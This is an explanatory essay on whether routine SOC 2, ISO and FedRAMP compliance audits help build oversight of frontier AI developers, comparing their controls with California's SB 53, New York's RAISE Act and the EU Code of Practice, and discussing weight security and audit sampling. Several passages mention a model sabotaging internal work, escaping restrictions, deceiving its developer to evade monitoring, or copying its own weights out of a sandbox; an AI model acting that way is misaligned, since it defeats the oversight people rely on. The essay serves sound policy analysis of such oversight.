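# Whether routine compliance audits build capacity for frontier AI oversight

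## SOC 2, ISO and FedRAMP audits, and what frontier AI oversight needs

In a routine compliance audit, an outside party periodically examines a company against a general standard. Companies that sell software to businesses or governments, including those that build the most capable AI models, go through these audits because their customers ask for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hold SOC 2 reports (an accountant's opinion on how a company runs and protects a service), certificates under standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and clearances from FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. The audits examine controls, which are rules, procedures or technical measures meant to prevent or detect a given failure, such as a second factor at login or a manager's quarterly review of who can open a database.

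Frontier AI oversight means that outsiders check whether developers of the most capable models keep catastrophic risks within stated limits, and have the power to act on what they find. These risks include help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over the models. Some laws now place duties on frontier developers, but the practice of checking on them is new, and people can reasonably disagree about whether SOC 2, ISO and FedRAMP audits help build it.

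One view is that routine compliance audits do build capacity for frontier AI oversight. A company that has gone through several years of SOC 2 and ISO audits has written down its controls, named someone responsible for each, kept records that an outsider can follow, and become used to auditors asking for proof. A regulator who later asks for evidence about catastrophic risk can build on this, and would otherwise have to start with a company that has never had to give anyone evidence of its practices.

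The opposing view is that the audits teach a company to satisfy a checklist, which is a different skill from reducing risk, and that the badge on its website gives buyers and lawmakers much more confidence than the scope of the audit justifies. If so, the audits could weaken oversight, because lawmakers who believe these companies are already being checked have less reason to fund oversight.

### How a SOC 2 examination works

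The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the criteria for SOC 2. The current criteria date from 2017, and the institute revised the guidance for them in 2022, according to arc42's *SOC 2*, a reference page for software engineers. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 audit covers security, and the company chooses which of the others to add.

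For a SOC 2 audit, a company chooses a service, describes the system behind it and lists the controls intended to meet each criterion. A firm of certified public accountants then examines the description and the controls. In a Type 1 examination, the accountants judge whether the controls are suitably designed as of a single date. In a Type 2, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year. If one control is a quarterly access review, the accountants in a Type 1 read the procedure and judge whether it would catch a former employee whose account is still open. In a Type 2, they also check records of actual reviews, usually a sample, and note any that the company missed.

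A SOC 2 criterion states an aim, such as preventing unauthorized access to systems, and the company writes its own controls to meet it. Two companies can therefore both have clean SOC 2 reports that rest on quite different controls. None of the five SOC 2 categories concerns what an AI model can do.

A SOC 2 audit produces an attestation report, not a certificate. The Journal of Accountancy explains that the report contains the company's description of its system, management's assertion that the description is fair and the controls suitable, and the accountant's opinion on both, and that a Type 2 report adds the tests and their results. The accountant's opinion is the essential part. In Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, an auditor recalls a software vendor that had put together the description, the assertion and a list of controls without an accountant and passed them off as a SOC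 2 report.

Outsiders rarely see a real SOC 2 report either. Sensiba's *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report*, from another audit firm, says these reports are restricted to customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators because they describe the company's systems in detail. The inclusion of regulators matters if these reports are to be reused for AI oversight. A summary called SOC 3 is available for everyone else. A SOC 2 report has no expiry date, but customers expect a new one each year.

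### How ISO certification works

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards for management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles, reviews and corrections an organisation uses to run an activity. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers the development and use of AI.

Each standard has an annex of reference controls, 93 in the current ISO/IEC 27001 and 38 in ISO/IEC 42001. The company decides which controls apply to it and defends its choices in a document called the Statement of Applicability, so it has a good deal of say here too. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A company must have a process for assessing the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, but it decides how much risk is acceptable.

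A certification body, a private firm accredited by a national board, examines the company in two stages. In stage 1 its auditors read the documents (the scope, the risk assessment, the Statement of Applicability, the results of the company's own internal audits) and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2 they interview staff, inspect records and look for places where practice departs from the documents. They report these as nonconformities, the company corrects them, and the body issues a three-year certificate. Auditors return at least once a year for surveillance visits, which cover only part of the system, and repeat the full audit before the certificate expires. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2024) issued to Google, which includes a scope statement, follows this pattern. One cycle ended in May 2021 and the next in May 2024, with surveillance audits in between.

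An ISO certificate contains much less information than a SOC 2 report. It states that a management system conformed to a standard and lists the services covered, while a SOC 2 Type 2 report shows which tests the company failed. Certifiers can be more direct about the limits of certificates than their clients are. On a certificate for Google Cloud's quality management, EY CertifyPoint warns that a certificate based on samples is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the certified company.

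### How FedRAMP works

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, dates from 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. It is meant to let every federal agency that wants to use a cloud service rely on the same security assessment. It currently has two routes, the older Rev5 and the newer 20x. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the programme will take no new Rev5 certifications after 11 June 2027 and will maintain existing ones until at least the end of 2028.

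On the Rev5 route, the government picks the controls from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). More sensitive data requires more controls. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP implementation guide* lists 325 at the Moderate level and 421 at High. The provider documents how it meets each control, and a third-party assessor, a private firm hired by the provider, tests them. An agency that wants the service acts as sponsor, weighs the assessor's findings and signs an authorisation to operate. FedRAMP reviews the package and lists the service on its public Marketplace. After that, the provider keeps reporting on weaknesses and the assessor returns every year. Under its recognition rules, FedRAMP (2026) refuses evidence from any assessor it has not recognised, and an assessor that loses recognition twice cannot get it back.

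The 20x route, which the government announced in March 2025, needs no agency sponsor. In place of long written accounts of each control it has Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of a security outcome, such as logging every change or restricting network traffic. The provider writes software that keeps checking whether its service meets them. Under the certification rules of FedRAMP (2026), a provider needs at least two automated checks for each indicator at Class C and four at Class D. It must have verified the whole package itself within the previous seven days, and at Classes B to D it must add an independent assessment no more than three months old. (The classes replaced the old levels this year. B, C and D roughly match Low, Moderate and High, while A is a new entry class for low-risk pilots.)

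FedRAMP is still developing 20x. Its changelog shows that the first full Class C certification under 20x came only on 2 November 2026, and that requirements for a Class D pilot went out for comment in October (FedRAMP, 2026). After the second pilot phase, which drew 14 qualifying submissions, FedRAMP (2026) reported that assessors liked the collaboration but were unsure how deeply they should test. Cloud security has decades of practice behind it, so we should expect assessors to face the same uncertainty, probably to a greater degree, when they test whether a model can help somebody make a weapon.

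Neither route ends in a decision that a service is safe for all purposes, and each agency still has to decide for itself. FedRAMP changed its term from "authorization" to "certification" because too many people, inside and outside government, had taken an authorization to be a blanket acceptance of risk.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold

All three developers publish lists of their audits. Anthropic's are in *Claude for government* and its help pages; OpenAI's are in *Security & privacy* and, product by product, in *Product compliance status* (2026). Google spreads its own over many pages, among them the certification list for Gemini for Google Cloud. In late 2026 the holdings look like this:

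| Developer | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Type 1 and Type 2, commercial products | Commercial products | AI management system, since January 2025 | Claude for Government at High, inside a Palantir service; Claude Enterprise "in process" for 20x Moderate |
| OpenAI | Type 2, API and ChatGPT business products | API, Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise and related products | Consumer and business products and models | ChatGPT Enterprise and API at 20x Moderate |
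| Google | Google Cloud services, including Gemini for Google Cloud | Google Cloud services, including Gemini for Google Cloud | Google Cloud, Workspace and the Gemini app | More than 150 cloud services at High; Gemini for Government at 20x Class B (Low) |

Each document covers only the system or scope described in it.

In the FedRAMP column, Anthropic's High status belongs to a Palantir platform that Claude for Government runs on. FedRAMP's Marketplace entry, *Palantir Federal Cloud Service*, dates that certification to November 2024. OpenAI (2026) announced its Moderate authorisation in April, half a year before the first full certification at that class, so that authorisation dates from the pilot. According to Google Cloud (2026), Google's Gemini for Government is listed at the lower Class B and had authorisation from one agency in June.

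More important for frontier risk, no FedRAMP entry in the table is a judgement about a model. "AI models are software components, not cloud services," Anthropic explains to its government customers, and Google Cloud likewise tells readers that individual language models get no authorisation of their own. What FedRAMP certifies is the environment that hosts them. Anthropic adds that Claude for Government typically receives new models shortly after their commercial release, so a much more capable model can move into the same certified environment. (Amazon clears each Claude model separately for its government cloud, which is a partial exception, though the clearance is still a FedRAMP one and concerns the security of a cloud service.)

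OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 scope comes closest to frontier AI oversight because it includes models as well as products. But the auditor examines a management system, and a company with a well-run management system can still make a poor decision about a dangerous model.

### What frontier AI oversight has to judge

An overseer of frontier AI has to judge at least five things. The first is what the model can do, including whether it could guide a novice through making a pathogen, break into a hospital's network unaided, or carry out AI research with little human help. Developers test for such dangerous capabilities before release, but it is hard to know whether the testers tried hard enough, because a model that fails a task with one set of prompts and tools may succeed with another.

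Safeguards also matter to an overseer. These are the model's trained refusals, the filters that block dangerous requests, and the monitoring of accounts. The overseer wants to know how long a determined and skilled attacker would need to get around them, which the existence of a misuse policy does not show.

Routine audits come closest to addressing frontier risk when they cover the security of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, and routine audits already check access controls, logging and staff screening. But the audit scopes that developers publish list customer products. OpenAI's table runs from ChatGPT Business to Codex, and readers cannot tell from such a list whether an auditor examined the machines on which the company trains and stores an unreleased model.

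Internal use is easier to overlook. A developer may use its strongest model to write code and run experiments inside the company for months before any customer has access to it. If the model sabotages work or escapes its restrictions during that time, the harm begins before there is a product to audit.

Lastly, an overseer has to see who decided to release a model or hold it back, what evidence they used, which limit they applied, and whether anyone who objected had the power to block the decision.

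*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) examines third-party assessment of safety and security practices at the leading AI companies, which is the kind of audit that routine compliance audits would have to build capacity for. Its co-authors include people from both AI evaluation groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, and UL Solutions, a company with a long history in product-safety certification.

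### Oversight capacity in three parts

Oversight capacity is the ability to produce, check and act on evidence about catastrophic risk. The company must be able to produce the evidence, and the auditor must be able to check it and notice what the company left out. The regulator must be able to act on it, which takes staff who understand the finding, a limit to compare it with, and legal power to order a change.

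Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights. The company needs an inventory of every copy, logs of who has accessed them, and the results of a simulated attack. The auditor needs to know enough about such attackers to judge whether the simulation resembled a real attack. The regulator needs to have decided beforehand how much protection is enough, and needs the power to delay a training run or release if the company falls short. A SOC 2 Type 2 report might help somewhat with the company's part by showing that it reviews access on schedule and keeps the records. It doesn't give an auditor knowledge of state-backed intrusions or a regulator a threshold for adequate protection.

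The parts depend on one another, so excellent logs are of little use to an agency that can't order anything. But a gain in one part should still count when the other two lag behind, because record-keeping and professional habits take years to develop, while a legislature can pass a law in a single session. A routine audit can fairly be said to add to oversight capacity if it leaves the company, the auditor or the regulator better able to handle at least one of the five matters above. It reduces capacity if it ties up the people who would otherwise do that work, or persuades them that somebody has already done it.

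### Who holds each position

No single work appears to make the whole capacity-building argument, but Anthropic makes part of it. When it received its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the audit firm Schellman, Anthropic (2025) presented it as evidence of its commitment to AI safety, and *Voluntary commitments* describes such certificates as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". Anthropic has a commercial interest in claiming that the certificate already proves this, and the capacity argument doesn't need so strong a claim. *Voluntary commitments* separately lists testing models before release, which is the part of Anthropic's work that bears most directly on dangerous capabilities.

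In *FedRAMP's Biggest Modernization in a Decade Opens New Doors* (2026), Schellman reports that it has assessed more than 200 cloud offerings for FedRAMP. A frontier developer therefore already works with an auditor that has long experience of government work. Schellman does not argue there that routine audits build capacity for frontier AI oversight, and its FedRAMP experience doesn't show whether it could judge a bioweapons evaluation.

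Some support for the sceptical position comes from FedRAMP itself. In its review of the 20x pilot, FedRAMP praised the new route for freeing security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance and performative security", a harsh criticism of the route that most certified services had taken. It has also abolished the lists in which providers promised to fix known weaknesses by a given date, on the ground that providers mostly used them to live with the weaknesses. An agency launching a replacement has some motive to criticise the old scheme, so these remarks should carry less weight, but they are still admissions by the body that ran it. They concern cloud security rather than catastrophic AI risk, so the sceptical case, too, has to be pieced together from indirect evidence.

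FedRAMP has nonetheless built a small version of the path from routine audits to stricter assessment that optimists have in mind. A provider can enter Class A with a SOC 2 Type 2 report from the past twelve months. In *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026), FedRAMP acknowledges public concerns about the quality of these reports but accepts them for pilots of negligible or low risk, to draw providers towards a stricter certification within about two years. The SOC 2 report earns no credit towards Class B, C or D, where a provider has to meet all the rules of the class and bring a new independent assessment. Even at Class A, FedRAMP warns that an answer amounting to "see SOC 2 report" is not much help.

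## Which documented controls carry over to frontier-risk rules

Two American states and the European Union have passed rules aimed at catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models. A developer that goes through SOC 2 and ISO audits can reuse some of its written controls to comply with these rules. Security controls carry over best, and the more a duty concerns the model's own capabilities, the less well the existing controls fit.

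### What the three sets of rules require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law's text, as recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires these large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the developer's response, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight.

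SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. With each new model, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary about internal use, by default every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

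New York's RAISE Act is nearly a copy of California's law. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and on 27 March 2026 signed amendments that align it with the California law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 developers have the final text but no duties under it. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also creates an office inside the state's financial regulator, funded by the developers, that can write further rules. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a developer breaks its own framework.

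The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The duties for models with systemic risk began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Those powers include demanding access to a model and ordering its recall.

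The Act states these duties briefly, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the detail. The European Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is an unofficial edition of the full text. The Code's Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to define risk tiers, test their models against them, and proceed with development, release or use only if they find the risk acceptable. They explain that decision to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the day of release. Neither state law contains an equivalent commitment to hold a model back.

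### Audits, standards and credit for certificates

None of these rules requires an outside audit of the company. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The enacted law only requires developers to describe their approach to third-party assessment and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that none did.

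Under the EU Code, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a new model unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed, or they searched properly and could not find any evaluators. An evaluator who spends a month trying to get weapons advice out of a model is doing a different job from an auditor who samples access reviews. Signatories also need regular outside security reviews if their own expertise is inadequate.

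All three sets of rules mention international standards. In California and New York, the framework must describe how the developer incorporates them, so a company could cite its ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 certificates in it. The Code's preamble also allows a signatory to use such standards, but only as far as they cover the same matters as the chapter. This limits how much a signatory can rely on the existing ISO standards, which cover few of those matters.

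No certificate counts as compliance with any of the three sets of rules. The only substitute the state laws allow is for incident reporting, where a developer can instead follow a federal scheme that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to conform, but an international ISO/IEC standard does not automatically count as one. Even signing and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A company's routine audits can therefore help only where the controls they cover overlap with what the rules require.

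### Comparing the controls

The table sets the frontier duties beside the nearest thing that a SOC 2, ISO or FedRAMP audit examines.

| Carry-over | Matter | Nearest routine control | What the frontier rules add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Access control | Approve, limit and review each person's access | Protection of unreleased weights, in the EU against named kinds of attacker |
| Direct | Incident response | Detect, escalate, fix and record security incidents | Fixed deadlines, and incidents that a model causes itself |
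| Direct | Change management | Test and approve changes before they go live | A fresh risk assessment when a model changes materially |
| Partial | Risk assessment | Score risks against the company's own criteria | Model tests and worked-out scenarios of catastrophe |
| Partial | Internal audit | Check that staff follow the management system | Assurance that the risk process is adequate |
| Partial | Management review | Senior managers review the system at set intervals | Oversight by a board committee or independent body |
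| None | Capability thresholds | Performance targets for a service | Levels of dangerous capability, and tests against them |
| None | Adequacy of safeguards | Penetration tests of the service | Evidence that refusals and filters withstand attack |
| None | Misaligned behaviour | Screening and monitoring of staff | Management of the risk that a model evades control |
| None | Release decisions | Sign-off on a software change | A reasoned judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable |

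The borders between these groups are a matter of judgement, and even controls in the direct group need some new work. For example, a company with a SOC 2 report already has an incident response procedure with an on-call rota, a severity scale and somebody who decides when to notify customers. It can add the regulators' deadlines to that procedure, though the EU's are tighter than California's and vary with the harm. The Code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach and ten for a death.

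Recognising an incident is harder. In California, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Ordinary security monitoring looks for intruders and faults, so it wouldn't necessarily flag such deception. The rules also differ on theft of weights, the most familiar kind of incident. In California and New York, it meets the definition only if death or injury results, while the Code's five-day deadline expressly covers it. A developer therefore can't apply its existing definition of a breach everywhere.

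Change management carries over because software companies already hold a change until somebody has tested and approved it. Signatories to the EU Code need the same hold, because if they deliberately change a model in a way that undermines its safety case, they must redo the assessment before the change reaches the market. A change ticket records that engineers gave the model a new tool, but the company must run an evaluation to find out whether the tool makes the model much better at breaking into networks.

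Controls in the partial group keep their form but are used to check something different. An internal auditor under an ISO standard checks whether the company does what its documents require. The Code calls for someone to assure the board that the risk process is adequate, and an auditor can't do that by checking practice against weak documents. The Code also describes an arrangement in which the executive who monitors risk has no responsibility for research or products, and a company may have held ISO certificates for years without separating those jobs.

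The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security guidance for cloud services, tries to narrow the gap with its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). The guidelines direct auditors to collect a developer's SOC 2 and ISO reports and then confirm that the training environments were in scope. Auditors also check that models went through adversarial testing before release and that the findings led to fixes. An auditor who follows the guidelines would learn much more about a model than a SOC 2 examination reveals, but a record of testing doesn't show whether the testers were competent.

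### Who can reach the weights

Suppose a developer has trained a model that it has not released, and forty engineers can read the files that hold its weights.

The SOC 2 criteria on logical access (CC6.1 to CC6.3) call for the company to restrict access to protected information, authorise people before giving them credentials, and change or remove access as their roles change. They also call for attention to least privilege, the principle that people get only the access their work needs. An accountant would pick a sample from the list of forty and look for an approval and a recent review for each one sampled.

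Control A.8.2 of ISO/IEC 27001 is one sentence requiring the company to restrict and manage privileged access rights. NIST's control AC-6, which applies to FedRAMP services on the Rev5 route, is more specific. It applies least privilege to programs as well as people, and at the Moderate level it adds periodic reviews and a log of what privileged users do. If each of the forty engineers has a documented reason for access, the company could well pass all three.

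SOC 2, ISO and NIST do not specify a type of attacker to defend against. Under SOC 2 and ISO, the company chooses which threats to address through its own risk assessment. NIST grades its standard sets of controls by how much harm a breach would do. According to its guidance, those sets do not specifically address advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders, often working for a state, who stay inside a network for months).

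The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, approached the problem from the other end in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It first described five classes of attacker and then defined a security level for each, according to whom the company could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs, with a few days and about $1,000.
- SL2: a capable professional, with several weeks and up to $10,000.
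- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders, or roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state cyber units, with about a hundred people, a year and $10 million.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with around a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion.

The EU Code takes the same approach, requiring each signatory to write down a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary in Zacherl defines these external threats as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company, which nearly matches RAND's description of SL3. METR's example framework for developers also sets SL3 as the minimum. The Code requires signatories to consider other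 attackers they expect, but it does not require every signatory to withstand attacks by a state. SB 53 is even vaguer and calls only for practices that protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties".

The work changes a good deal for the forty engineers when the rules specify an attacker. The Code calls for a register of every device that stores the weights, alerts when somebody copies them to an unmanaged device, and encryption in storage and in transit. It also calls for giving fewer people access and running background checks on those who have it. Most of the forty could probably do their jobs through an interface that lets them run the model but limits how much data comes out. Routine controls may be stricter on access checks, since many companies already do them quarterly and the Code calls for them at least every six months.

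But an access review can't reveal that one of the forty works for a competitor, or that a criminal group has taken over an engineer's laptop, because in both cases the access is authorised. Detecting either takes monitoring and simulated attacks by people as skilled as the assumed attacker. The Code also treats AI models as possible insiders and calls for sandboxes to stop a model from copying its own weights out. A SOC 2 user list might show the account the model runs under, but the usual questions about job role and continued employment make little sense for a model.

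A company with good access controls has already done some of the work for SL3 and should build on it. However, its SOC 2 report doesn't establish which security level the company has reached.

### Whether a model has crossed a biological-weapons threshold

Every signatory of the EU Code has to assess four risks, one of which covers help with biological weapons. Suppose a company sets a tier that a model reaches when it gives someone with basic biology training substantial help in making a known pathogen. The company's routine compliance audits give it almost no basis for deciding whether a model has reached that tier.

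The Code requires such tiers to be measurable, so somebody has to turn "substantial help" into a test result. The result might be a score on questions about failed laboratory procedures, or the difference in success between novices who use the model and novices who don't. The testers have to try at least as hard as a real attacker would, using extra training, better prompts and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The Code gives 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most such tests. It also calls for a team that combines skill in testing models with knowledge of the field, for example from a relevant doctorate or three years of work.

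Suppose the results conflict. The model beats specialists on the written questions, but in a small trial the novices who used it did only slightly better than those who didn't, and the difference could be due to chance. The Code requires a safety margin for weak testing and for later improvement of the model, which is a reason to treat the threshold as crossed. But it does not fix the size of the margin, so somebody has to judge how much of the work depends on laboratory skill that text cannot teach, and how much better the model might do in six months with new tools.

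ISO/IEC 42001 is the only standard among the routine audits that concerns AI, so it seems the natural place to look for help. It requires a company to set criteria for acceptable AI risk, identify its risks, estimate their likelihood and their effects on the company, individuals and society, and compare the results with its criteria. The company then chooses controls and writes a plan to implement them, and designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. The standard also requires a separate assessment of how an AI system could affect people and society. Repeating the process should give consistent and comparable results.

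These controls are sensible, and a company could use them to make its decision about the pathogen. But the company chooses the criteria, and the standard prescribes no biological test. An auditor can establish that the company followed its process and that the right manager signed. The auditor could find the process in order whether the company entered biological misuse in its register as "unlikely, accepted" after a weak test or stopped the release after a strong one.

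Like ISO/IEC 42001, SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave developers to set their own thresholds, and the Code mostly does too. The frontier laws improve on the ISO standard mainly by letting outsiders see those thresholds and hold developers to them. Under the two state laws, a developer must publish a framework that describes its thresholds and can face a penalty for breaking it. In the EU, it must justify its tiers to an office that can demand access to the model. An ISO auditor has no authority over a release, and the public sees only the certificate.

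### The gap in SOC 2

SOC 2 helps even less with such decisions, because none of its criteria are specific to AI. An accountant can use them to examine an AI product, but would treat it like any other service that has to be secure and available, such as a payroll system.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is revising the SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria. It opened a public consultation in late October 2026 (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026) and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). In November it also proposed changes to how a company describes its system in the report (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). Both sets of changes are still proposals, and SOC 2 examinations continue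 under the existing criteria.

The revision will probably cover AI, but perhaps not frontier risks. Before the draft appeared, KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* told accountants to expect "new or enhanced considerations" for AI. The AI risks it listed for SOC reports were data quality, model reliability, bias, explainability, security, confidentiality and privacy. These are concerns for customers who rely on an AI service. A model could do well on nearly all of them and still give useful advice on growing a pathogen.

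The institute has a second AI project, with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, describes the result as a certification that reviews the business risk of AI systems and agents. Business risk can overlap with catastrophic risk, for instance when an agent breaks into somebody else's network, but it is primarily about the customer's losses.

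### Whether the habit of writing controls down is enough

Defenders of routine audits can accept all of this and still argue that the habit of documenting controls matters more than what the controls cover. In their view, a company that has learned to write down a rule, give it an owner and keep proof that it was followed will do the same for biological thresholds when asked.

There is something to this. In the pathogen example, the company is in a much better position if it wrote down before the tests what result would count as crossing the threshold. Otherwise the people who want to release the model can argue afterwards that the written questions were too easy or that the novices were unusually good. The EU Code also asks for the conditions under which the company's justification would stop holding, and for an account of how it made the decision. A company used to audits would find these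 routine to produce. (Keeping records for a regulator is a duty of its own, and whether writing things down changes what companies do is a further question.)

It is less clear whether routine audits helped developers write frontier frameworks. The California legislature found that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required any. Years of SOC 2 work may have made that easier, but the developers may equally have acted because their researchers were worried, and no evidence shows which explanation is right. The legislature objected that reporting was not consistent and sufficient across all developers, which suggests that they lacked common content more than the ability to write a document.

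Preparing for a SOC 2 examination teaches a company to promise only what it can prove, and this habit can also do harm. If the company writes that managers review access every month and they miss a month, the accountant notes an exception, so a prudent company writes "quarterly". This is reasonable for access reviews, where quarterly checks provide most of the benefit of monthly ones. But a company that applies the same prudence to a biological threshold chooses a high threshold or vague wording, because California and New York can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, and a vague framework is hard to break. The Code offers some protection because it requires measurable tiers, at least one of which must lie beyond what the model can already do.

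The habit of documenting controls is useful where the company already knows what a good rule looks like, as it does for access to the weights. For biological capability, the company first needs people who can say which results are worrying, and they are unlikely to be on the team that prepares the SOC 2 audit.

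## What audit records can and cannot show a regulator

Nearly every software company has a control for removing the access of people who leave, and it produces records that an outsider can check. What a regulator could learn from those records depends on how the accountant tests them, what is kept afterwards and who may see it.

### One control through a SOC 2 Type 2 examination

Suppose a developer writes in its system description that it closes the accounts of departing staff and contractors within one working day. Its managers sign an assertion that this control worked all year, and an accountant tests it.

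The accountant first needs the population, which is every occasion in the period when the control should have operated. For a weekly control, that is a list of weeks. User accounts need closing only when somebody leaves, so the accountant asks for a list of all departures, as Keiter's *SOC 2 Challenges* explains. The company supplies the list, and the accountant can't test a departure that is missing from it, so a careful accountant compares it with another record, such as payroll.

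The accountant then has to decide how to select the sample, how many items to test and what rate of failure to tolerate, according to the audit firm Linford & Co. Suppose the accountant picks 25 people who left the company at random and asks for each person's leaving date and the log entry that shows when their account was closed. The company closed 24 of the accounts by its deadline but left one open for six days. The accountant records the late closure as an exception, next to the description of the test.

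The exception probably won't change the accountant's opinion. CertPro's *Common SOC 2 Audit Exceptions and How to Avoid Them* notes that the vast majority of SOC 2 reports carry clean opinions, including those with exceptions, because the opinion depends on how serious and widespread the failures are. In Prog Leasing's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), which covers an American lease-to-own company, the accountant concludes that the controls worked "in all material respects", and the last section contains management's response to the exceptions. OneTrust's *SOC 2 Report*, on a privacy software company, also has a clean opinion and a management response to exceptions. In both reports, the accountants state that they did not test management's response. If our developer writes in its response that nobody used the late account, a regulator has only the developer's word for it.

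Both reports also exclude the outside companies that host the service. A report on a developer that trains its models on rented computers could have a similar exclusion. A regulator would then also need the cloud provider's report to learn anything about the building where the model weights are stored.

### What remains after the audit

The company keeps the original tickets and logs for as long as its policies, contracts and any applicable law require. The accountant has working papers, which can include the client's evidence, the analysis and the correspondence behind the conclusions. The Journal of Accountancy advises firms to keep enough detail for a similarly experienced professional to repeat the work.

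State rules set how long accountants must keep audit records. The Arkansas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Records retention for professional services* (2026), for example, sets a minimum of five years from the date of the report. A financial audit standard described in Journal of Accountancy (2006) had the same minimum and did not let auditors support their conclusions with oral explanations alone.

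The audit papers on our developer would document 25 departures closely and the other 975 hardly at all. If a regulator learned two years later that an engineer had kept access to unreleased weights after leaving, there would be a 1 in 40 chance that the accountant had tested that engineer's account. Otherwise the regulator would depend on whatever logs the company still had.

### The sampling arithmetic

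If a share *p* of the items in a large population fail, the chance that one random item passes is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 25 sampled items pass is about (1 − *p*)^25. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore about 1 − (1 − *p*)^25.

| How many items fail | Chance that a sample of 25 includes a failure | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 29 |
| 5% | 72% | 59 |
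| 1% | 22% | 299 |
| One item in 10,000 | 0.25% | 9,500 |

A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it may look. An accountant who finds no failures in a sample of 25 items can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 11%.

Sampling is usually good enough for checking whether a company closes former employees' accounts on time. Late closures are similar to one another and seldom do great damage, so the main concern is how often they happen. If the company closes 5% of accounts late, two annual audits together have a 92% chance of finding at least one late closure.

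Suppose the logs show 10,000 transfers out of the system that stores unreleased weights, and one of them was a theft. A random sample of 25 transfers would have a 1 in 400 chance of including it. The failure rate is also the wrong thing to measure, because it would be tiny even though a model had been stolen.

(Some grave matters don't have this problem. A developer makes only a few major release decisions a year, and an overseer can look at every one. The difficulty there is judging the decision, and a larger sample doesn't help with that.)

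Auditors can improve their chances of detecting weight theft by choosing which transfers to inspect. Weight files are very large, so an auditor might inspect the 200 largest transfers instead of a random sample. That would catch somebody who copied the whole file at once, but not somebody who took it in small pieces over a month. The auditor also could not use a sample chosen for risk to make estimates about the other 9,800 transfers.

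Software can instead test every record, for example by checking that each transfer went to an approved machine. This eliminates sampling error, but the software still misses transfers that nobody logged and improper transfers to approved machines. If one transfer in 10,000 is a theft and the software wrongly flags 1% of legitimate transfers, somebody has to check about 100 false alarms to find each theft.

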